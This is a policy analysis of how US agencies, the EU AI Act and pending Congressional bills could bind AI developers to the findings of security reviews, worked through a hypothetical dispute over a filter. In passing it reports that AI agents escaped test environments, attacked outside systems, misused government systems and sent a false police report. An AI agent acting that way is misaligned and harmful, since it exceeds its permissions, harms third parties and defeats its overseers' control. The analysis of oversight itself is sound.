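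A company that breaks a final order faces civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken a 2012 privacy order. The penalty was large enough to worry AI developers, but it came seven years after the order.

The FTC has one faster tool, Section 13(b) of the Act, which lets it ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction against a company that "is about to violate" the law, so it could act before a launch. Judges have granted temporary orders within days against obvious frauds, but a disputed bypass is not an obvious fraud, and the FTC would have to show that it was likely to win and that stopping the launch served the public interest. The developer would be able to show an independent judge its tests on current software before the launch was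 stopped or very soon after, which Anthropic could not do in June.

### The inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and others

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had by then disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems.

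The FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands on 14 October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. If that is accurate, the demand would probably cover a CAISI finding in a developer's files, whatever the developer had done about it. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

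Anthropic filed for a stock market listing the same day and warned investors in the filing that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The warning is weak evidence of what the FTC wants, since companies list almost every risk in such filings. By 4 November the agency had not announced any formal action against either company or a date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). No complaint, settlement or change to a model is known to have followed by early December.

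The incidents don't fit Section 5 especially well. Many involved unreleased models in tests, and the known victims were mostly companies and public bodies. Infobae mentions a false murder report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, and agents that tried to fill in visa forms on a State Department website. It is hard to say which consumers these incidents injured. The FTC's request for marketing materials suggests that it is also considering a deception claim, which would only require showing that the companies misled customers about their safeguards.

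States are already making that argument under their own consumer laws. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in their own state's courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

Ferguson also co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force. In October, after Anthropic's models had misused government systems, the group announced that every AI company must report incidents immediately and remedy them. No official is known to have cited a statute that makes this binding, but a company that ignored the announcement would be defying the head of an agency that can demand its records.

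### Risks that don't injure consumers

The FTC cannot act on a risk to national security as such. Section 45(n) lets it treat established public policy as evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the main basis for that finding. The FTC would have trouble identifying an injured consumer if reviewers found that a model could help a foreign army disable American radar. If the model could instead help someone shut down a city's electricity, the FTC could point to the households that would lose power, but it would still have to show that the injury was likely and not just possible.

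The requirement that injury be likely is a serious obstacle for the gravest findings, because some of the attacks that worry reviewers are improbable but would be catastrophic. The FTC has long argued that a small chance of very great harm can count as likely injury, and its commissioners said so in *LabMD*. The appeals court decided that case on other grounds and left the question open.

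## The European Commission's power to demand mitigation

The European Union has a law written to make AI developers reduce the risks of their models, which American officials have tried to do through export controls and government contracts. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can test a powerful model, ask the developer to reduce the risks it finds, and fine a developer that refuses. It does not have to identify an export or an injured consumer. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Some bills in the US Congress contain similar steps.

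The strongest powers apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, could spread widely and could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission included cyber offence among the risks. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers.

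### From an alert to a demand

The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out the steps in *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*.

| Article | Step | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | A panel of independent scientists sends the AI Office a "qualified alert" | The panel has reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level |
| 91 | The Commission requests documents and information | It states its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines |
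| 92 | The AI Office or outside experts evaluate the model | The information is insufficient to judge compliance, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | The Commission requests mitigation | The evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
| 93 | The Commission requests that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |

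The Commission can skip the alert and start with a request for information, and it can fine a developer that ignores the request. The American request to limit GPT-5.6 carried no such penalty, at least formally.

Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission asks for mitigation, but it does not clearly require one before the Commission asks for a withdrawal or recall. The Commission might therefore be able to ask for a model's withdrawal without evaluating it first. A developer would object that a harsher step should require at least as much evidence, and EU courts require such measures to be proportionate.

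### The bypass under European law

If the developer in the invented dispute sold its model in the EU without the conversation-wide filter, the Commission would first have to learn about the bypass. American reviewers have no duty to tell the Commission, but the scientific panel could send an alert, or one of the developer's employees could use the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

When the Commission asks for documents, the developer can make its case by sending its tests on current software. But the Commission can fine the developer for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

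If the AI Office then evaluates the model, it can insist on much deeper access than American reviewers can. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted in July, lets the office ask for the model's weights and for as much access as the developer's own employees have. The office can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity. The developer can object that an outside expert is not independent, or that the access goes beyond what the evaluation needs.

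The main disagreement would probably be about the result. The developer would argue that free tools can already carry out the same attacks, so the risk is not specific to advanced models and does not meet the legal definition. The Commission could answer that the model lets people with little skill attack many hospitals at once. Anthropic made an argument like the developer's about Fable 5 in June, but the export rules did not require American officials to answer it.

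The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue, a formal discussion with the developer, before it requests information, access or a measure. The developer could use the dialogue to propose a cheaper fix, but it cannot require the office to hold one. It has a firmer right to respond under an EU law on product inspections, whose safeguards also apply to model developers, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. That law entitles a company to the exact grounds for a measure and at least 10 working days to respond before officials adopt it. In an emergency, officials can act first and hear the company afterwards.

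### Commitments that end the matter

The parties can also settle without anyone deciding who was right. During the structured dialogue, the developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. In the invented case, the developer might offer to run the filter for ordinary users and leave it off for hospital security staff whose identity it has verified. Article 93 does not require the developer to admit that the finding was correct or the Commission to accept the offer.

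The result would be much like an FTC consent order. It would be more definite than the promises Anthropic made to Commerce Secretary Lutnick in June, because the commitments would be part of a formal decision.

Under the July rules, the Commission can still reopen proceedings it has closed if the developer breaks its commitments, the measures turn out to be ineffective, the developer gave it misleading information, or the risk changes significantly. A commitment to run one particular filter might not keep the case closed for long, since attackers may find a way around the filter within months.

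### Fines, hearings and the courts

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The Commission can fine a developer if it finds that the developer intentionally or negligently breached its duties under the Act, refused access to a model, or did not carry out a requested measure. It must set the fine in proportion to the gravity and length of the breach. Article 101 does not list a broken commitment as a separate ground, so the Commission might have to show that the developer also breached one of its duties under the Act.

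A rich developer could in theory pay the fine and leave the model unchanged, though the Commission could presumably fine it again. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which mount up until a company complies, but it does not clearly authorise them and sets no rate for them.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus supporting evidence. The developer can read the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see much more of the file under confidentiality terms. Anthropic had nothing comparable in June. But the developer cannot see the file until the preliminary findings arrive, and by then the Commission may already have asked for the filter.

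The developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount and can cancel, reduce or increase it. American judges who find fault with an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act usually have to send it back to the agency instead of making their own.

The developer would challenge the request for the filter under the EU's general rules on judicial review. It would have two months to file and would have to show that the request had legal effects, which should be possible because ignoring the request can lead to a fine. Judges tend to accept the Commission's view of complex technical questions unless it has made a clear error. A case often takes years, and the request stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it.

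The ordinary steps are too slow when a developer plans to launch in three weeks. For urgent cases, the July rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage. A developer could reasonably challenge such an order because Articles 90 to 93 contain no power to impose interim measures, and the Commission created this one in a regulation that was supposed to cover procedure.

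### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale. Another set, on copyright and transparency, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the recipients included Chinese companies, but the Commission did not publish their names.

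OpenAI and Anthropic soon became the focus because their agents had attacked outside systems over the summer. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said officials wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but she said officials had learned of some from the press. She also said developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

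The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*).

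The Commission is not known to have requested mitigation under Article 93, evaluated a model under Article 92 or fined a developer. Any proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would concern how the companies contain their own agents, so those proceedings might reveal little about how the Commission would handle a disputed finding on a safeguard like the one in the invented example.

### Criticisms and replies

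Critics say the Commission is too slow. It took four months to send questions and collect answers, while the American government got Fable 5 taken offline within hours and a new classifier added within three weeks. Virkkunen told ECO that enforcement always starts with requests for information and that investigations can follow. Some of the delay exists because developers have a right to a written explanation and time to reply. But a developer can release several new models in the time a full case takes, so the Commission's power would probably be most effective if used to secure early commitments from developers.

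Article 93 expressly covers restriction, withdrawal and recall of models. This contradicts Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, who told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. His claim that the Office's most serious power is to impose fines is stronger, because a fine is the only sanction in Article 101 if a developer ignores a request to withdraw a model.

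Others doubt that the Commission has enough experts to win a technical argument with a leading developer. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and The Next Web put the unit with the new powers at 36 people in July. The Commission can also draw on the 60 members of the scientific panel, the EU's cybersecurity agency and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, Alessandro Abate. In September it said it was building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These measures are sensible, but nobody can tell whether they are enough until the Commission completes an evaluation.

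Models that developers keep out of Europe are a harder problem. The Commission sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June, The Next Web reported. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told the outlet that the Commission can reach developers based in the United States, and that blocking an evaluation can itself lead to a fine. Her argument is convincing for a foreign company that sells its model in Europe, but less so for a model the company does not offer there.

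The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this did not give companies enough legal certainty. He thinks some risks need mitigation before launch. On a narrow reading of the Act, the developer in the invented dispute could refuse to discuss its filter with the Commission until it launched the model in Europe.

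The developer could also launch only outside the EU and never add the filter. Virkkunen might accept that outcome, since she has said that a company should not market a system it considers very dangerous (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). But European hospitals would still face attackers who used the model from other countries, and the hospitals' security staff could not use it to look for vulnerabilities. The Commission's influence over such a developer depends on how much the developer wants European customers. It may also depend on the US government, because President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google in July under a different law.

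## Bills that would make review findings binding

No federal law in the United States requires a developer to act on the findings of a security review. Members of Congress have been trying to write one since at least the end of 2024, when the Senate's bipartisan *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. That Congress ended a few weeks later without passing it. Most of the serious proposals date from the second half of 2026, after the order against Anthropic and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

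The bills differ mainly in what happens when a reviewer and a developer disagree. Some would keep the model off the market until the developer makes the recommended change, while others would only require the developer to respond to the recommendation in writing.

### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It would make the NSA the reviewer, under regulations from the Commerce Department. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans before the model's first release and again after any substantial modification. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological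 weapons. Executive Order 14409, by contrast, covers only cyber capabilities.

The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. The agency would have 30 days for its review and could take another 30. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

Suppose the developer in the invented dispute submits its model on 1 March and hopes to launch three weeks later, on 22 March.

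| Date | Stage | When the developer may release the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The NSA gets access | Not yet |
| 31 March | The first 30 days end | If the NSA has neither finished nor extended the review |
| 30 April | The extension ends | If the NSA still has not finished |

If the NSA finishes on 20 March and recommends the conversation-wide filter, waiting for the deadline does not help the developer. It cannot launch without the filter on 30 April or any later date. Under the executive order, it would not need the filter.

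The deadline would stop officials from delaying a model indefinitely, but it would also give them a reason to recommend a change. If NSA reviewers are still unsure about the bypass on 29 April, they can allow the model to be released unchanged or ask for the filter as a precaution. Officials who expect to be blamed for any later attack will tend to ask for the filter.

The developer therefore needs a good way to object, but MeriTalk describes no appeal process. Without one, the developer could probably sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), because a recommendation that keeps a product off the market has legal consequences, as the wildlife officials' opinion did in *Bennett v. Spear*. But some of the evidence would probably be classified, and the case would take much longer than the review. A quick appeal to another part of the government would be more useful to a company with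 a launch date.

Commerce would also have to define "substantial modification" carefully. If adding the filter counted as one, the developer could face a second review for following the NSA's recommendation. The regulations could avoid this by exempting changes that only tighten a model's safeguards.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Three other proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and a revised version of the FRONTIER Act. Under all three, the regulator would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

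Schiff's bill would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Private bodies called independent verification organisations would assess the developer's risk controls. Schiff, a California Democrat, thinks competition makes voluntary limits hard to sustain, because companies that put safety first may fall behind. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quotes him saying in October that there is "just too much profit motive". A month earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies.

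If officials do nothing, a developer can still release its model under a voluntary review, but a licensing system keeps the model off the market unless the law sets a deadline. Under licensing, the developer in the invented dispute would need approval from a regulator that might share the reviewers' view of the filter. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A statute could still improve on that approach by requiring published criteria, written reasons and a decision by a fixed date.

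The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and had a discussion draft by early December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

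Today the developer and the reviewers have to settle how much risk is acceptable while the launch date approaches. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would decide much of that in advance by setting standards, and the developer could then try to show that its model met them without the filter. Evaluators inside the company might also find the bypass months before the planned launch, when fixing it would cost less.

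The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would probably cover an AI agent that broke into a hospital's network on its own, but it might not cover the bypass in the hypothetical dispute, because a human attacker tells the model what to do in that case. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight.

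Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately, so for up to a year and a half the secretary could stop a model without a binding standard to judge it by.

### Verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act

The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), describes in more detail how a disagreement would proceed. Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed it in July. It grew out of their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which they promoted in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

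The bill would require the largest developers to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The requirement would cover companies that had trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and that had also taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

The organisation would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. Safeguards would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This test favours the developer in the hypothetical dispute, because help for hospital security staff is a benefit.

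If the organisation still recommends the filter, it sends its report to the developer and Commerce at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about the recommendation, and the organisation then has seven days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send Commerce its response and the organisation's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

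None of these steps requires the developer to add the filter. The developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting what it had done, but the bill sets no separate penalty for rejecting a recommendation. A developer that honestly reported its disagreement would arguably have complied. Its position would be weaker if leaving out the filter broke its own published risk framework, because the bill makes such frameworks binding and lets Commerce set their minimum contents.

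A refusal would still be harder to hide than it is today, because Commerce would have the organisation's written opinion, state attorneys general could request the reports, and the public would see a summary.

The licensing rules give verification organisations a reason to be strict. Commerce would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the organisation had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. An organisation that was unsure about the bypass could protect its licence by recommending the filter. However, the developer chooses the organisation, and the bill does not expressly prevent it from switching to a more agreeable one. Commerce would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and those rules would need to address this problem.

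A spokesman for NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the audits in the June draft could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July text lets developers impose security rules on a verification organisation and remove trade secrets from the published report. It also exempts the reports from public records requests.

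### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

A serious enough finding could become binding. A verification organisation that thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The restriction could depend on particular safeguards, for example by forbidding the developer to offer the model without a filter.

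The order would have to state the conditions for ending it and, if a fix could remove the danger, describe the fix. The published passages of the June letter to Anthropic include neither conditions for ending the order nor a description of a fix.

The bypass in the hypothetical dispute would probably not meet the bill's threshold. The secretary would have to find a foreseeable and material risk that the model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For a cyber weapon, the model must also provide "assistance that is not publicly available". The developer's point about free attack tools would therefore be a legal defence, and officials would have to show what help the model provided beyond those tools.

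Comparisons with other AI models would help a developer less, because the bill excludes information that people can get in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic argued in June that rival models could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. That argument would not have met the terms of this exclusion, but the company could still have argued that help from a model on general sale is publicly available.

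Normally the secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing an order. If he thought there was no time, he would have to explain why in writing. The timetable for a provisional order that he served on 1 March would be:

- By 11 March, the developer applies for a hearing.
- By 10 April, the secretary decides the application.
- On 15 April, the order expires if he has not replaced it with a final one.

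At the hearing, the secretary would have to disclose everything he had relied on and show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and he could renew it if he made a new finding based on current facts. The developer could ask him at any time to lift the order, and he would have 14 days to answer.

Courts could review a provisional order only on a claim that the statute or the secretary's authority under it was unconstitutional. Once the order was final, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington under the ordinary APA standard. That is a clear improvement on export-control law, which mostly excludes APA review. But a developer might wait six weeks to reach a judge. The order against Anthropic lasted only 18 days, so it could have ended before a court examined the evidence under this procedure too.

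Breaking an emergency order could cost the developer up to $10 million a day. Anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason, even one from the president. Officials could try to avoid the rule by citing a different danger, such as the possible diversion of a model to foreign military-intelligence users, the stated reason for the June order. Oddly, they might therefore have more freedom to act on a lesser risk than on a catastrophic one.

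Trahan has since reworked the bill without Obernolte, who has not endorsed the changes. She published a section-by-section summary on 19 November but had not published the bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version expands incident reporting. It also adds audit and disclosure rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Hashim and colleagues criticise the revised bill for having no binding federal safety standards.

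| Bill | Who reviews | Whether a finding binds | How the developer contests it | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Yes, if the NSA meets its deadline | No special appeal reported; probably the APA | The developer cannot release the model |
| MONITOR Act | Verification organisations | Yes, because release needs approval | No special appeal reported; probably the APA | The developer cannot release the model |
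| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes, if the model fails a federal standard or the secretary blocks it | No special appeal reported; probably the APA | The developer cannot release the model |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Verification organisations | Only through an emergency order | A hearing at Commerce, then a federal court | Up to $10 million a day, and prison for wilful breaches |

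### Bills that stop short of a binding finding

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced models to take part in Energy Department testing. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, but one that took part could release its model whatever the tests found. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) notes that Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would also set up testing before release.

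A Senate draft would instead place developers under a duty of care, which requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. A finding would not bind the developer, but a hospital that was harmed could use it in court as evidence that the company had known about the bypass. The developer would have to persuade the court that leaving out the filter was reasonable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on another proposal, argues that liability creates the consequences for breaching a developer's other duties, but is the hardest part to define.

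Another bill would create an AI Safety Board. Opponents blocked it on 29 September, the day Trump and six companies signed their voluntary accord.

### Constitutional limits on approval before release

A law that required approval before release would face a First Amendment challenge. Courts presume that prior restraints, which are rules that stop speech before it happens, are invalid. The presumption would apply in full only if releasing a model is speech, a question no higher court has decided.

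If a binding review counts as a prior restraint on speech, the leading case on procedure would be *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that the board had to decide within a short, fixed time and that a court had to rule promptly on any ban. The board also had to prove that it could lawfully suppress the film.

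The American AI Security Act's time limit would help it under *Freedman*, although 60 days is long for a prior restraint. Its requirement that a developer first carry out the NSA's recommendations is harder to defend, because the developer would have to go to court to have that requirement lifted. The FRONTIER Act's delay before judicial review would raise a similar problem.

The government would argue that it was regulating what a tool does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that computer code for unlocking DVDs was speech, but let the government restrict what the code could do. Supporters of the bills could also cite *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), in which the Supreme Court did not require the *Freedman* procedures for park permits issued without regard to what speakers intended to say. The Court still required clear standards for officials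 and effective judicial review. A licensing law that let officials refuse any model they considered too dangerous, without saying how they would judge the danger, would be vulnerable whether or not the *Freedman* procedures applied.

Judges have sometimes accepted a prior restraint where the danger was grave. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. So a bill limited to serious weapons capabilities would have a better chance in court than one requiring a general licence for AI models. The developer's argument about free attack tools would matter here too.

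Due process is a smaller obstacle, because Congress can satisfy it by giving the developer notice, reasons and a timely hearing. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let regulators suspend a bank officer immediately and required a decision within 90 days of his request for a hearing. The FRONTIER Act's period is shorter, at 30 days. But a grand jury had already indicted the bank officer, which gave the Court an independent reason to think the suspension was justified. A referral from a verification organisation might provide similar support in an AI case, though it would carry less weight.

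A law that let a private verification organisation block a release by itself would be much easier to challenge in court than one that left the final decision to the government. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company did much of the administration, because a federal agency kept the final authority. The FRONTIER Act also keeps final authority with the government, since only the commerce secretary could stop a model.

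### Delay, political misuse and thin expertise

A mandatory review would delay releases for defenders as well as attackers. Hospitals could not use a new model to search their own software for security flaws until the NSA had finished studying the model. A company that updates its models every few weeks might also spend much of the year under review if officials treated each update as a substantial modification.

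Supporters can reply that some delay is the purpose of the review, and that the 13-day limit on GPT-5.6 did OpenAI little obvious damage. A law could also reduce the harm from delay by letting evaluators start while a model was still in training, and by letting selected hospitals and security firms use the finished model during the final checks.

The risk of political misuse is more serious. A federal judge found in August that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, and an administration with licensing power could do similar damage by leaving an application undecided. The FRONTIER Act would give the emergency power to the commerce secretary, who signed the June letter. He would appoint the under secretary for AI security, could overrule that person's technical advice, and would choose the hearing officer.

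However, officials already have this kind of influence. They limited GPT-5.6 without publishing an order and negotiated with Anthropic in private. A statute would at least require them to give reasons that a judge could read. The FRONTIER Act would also make them publish final orders and notify Congress of every order within three days. These protections would work much better against a weak case than against a plausible technical finding that officials had exaggerated for political reasons, because judges would hesitate to second-guess the finding.

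Critics also doubt that the government has enough experts. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a requirement to pass a CAISI review is only as effective as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. Under the American AI Security Act, each deadline missed for lack of staff would let a developer release its model without a completed review. A staff shortage could also harm developers by leading to crude recommendations.

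The bills propose either government or private reviewers. Gottheimer wants government reviewers because he thinks outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on private organisations, but a market of independent ones hardly exists yet. The FRONTIER Act's assessment duty would begin only after Commerce had licensed an organisation able to take on a client, so a slow start could delay it for years.

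The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch, because there are only about five leading developers to review. That seems right for the next few years if Congress funds the assessments. CAISI's budget of about $15 million would not cover a permanent team of evaluators inside each company.

### Prospects after the November elections

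Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. Lau and colleagues report that the party will hold at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

These majorities are not enough to pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation. Overriding a veto would take about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than the Democrats have. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for agreement between the parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

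Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the last weeks of the old Congress to pass a bill they preferred. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that negotiators were still far from agreeing on a possible Senate bill from John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants to pass his AI Kill Switch Act, which concerns emergency shutdowns, before January.

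The American AI Security Act and the SAFE AI Act each have a Republican sponsor, which gives them a better start than the MONITOR Act. In November, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen House members. Part of the industry now accepts the idea of a binding review. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent testing with government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic had earlier circulated a draft bill that Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considered much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

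### The dispute over state laws

Supporters of a binding federal review still disagree about whether it should replace state laws. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Tam writes in *United States* that Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

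The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would also stop states from requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model, if the purpose of the requirement was to reduce catastrophic risk. States would keep their general consumer laws, their rules protecting children and control over what their own agencies buy.

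In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backed the bill, argued for uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork". Developers have a fair complaint if several states demand different audits of the same model. But the complaint is weaker when a company can meet every state's rules by following the strictest one. Congress could also require states to accept a federal audit while leaving their other rules in place.

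In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping limits on state laws would make it do more harm than good. That draft would have overridden state rules for three years. The override in the July text covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

Trahan's revised bill would override only weaker state laws, and none of the three Commerce-based bills would now displace stronger ones. Lieu also says he would reject federal standards that states could not exceed. This position may unite Democrats, but it makes the bills less attractive to companies and Republicans, who wanted a single national rule in return for accepting federal oversight.

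States have their own reasons to act before Congress agrees on a law. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Existing state laws rely mostly on disclosure, audits and incident reports, so they would not clearly require the developer in the hypothetical dispute to add its filter. A state could pass a stronger law, and a company that wanted to sell its model there would have to comply or challenge the law in court.

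## Bills for emergency shutdown, and who should decide

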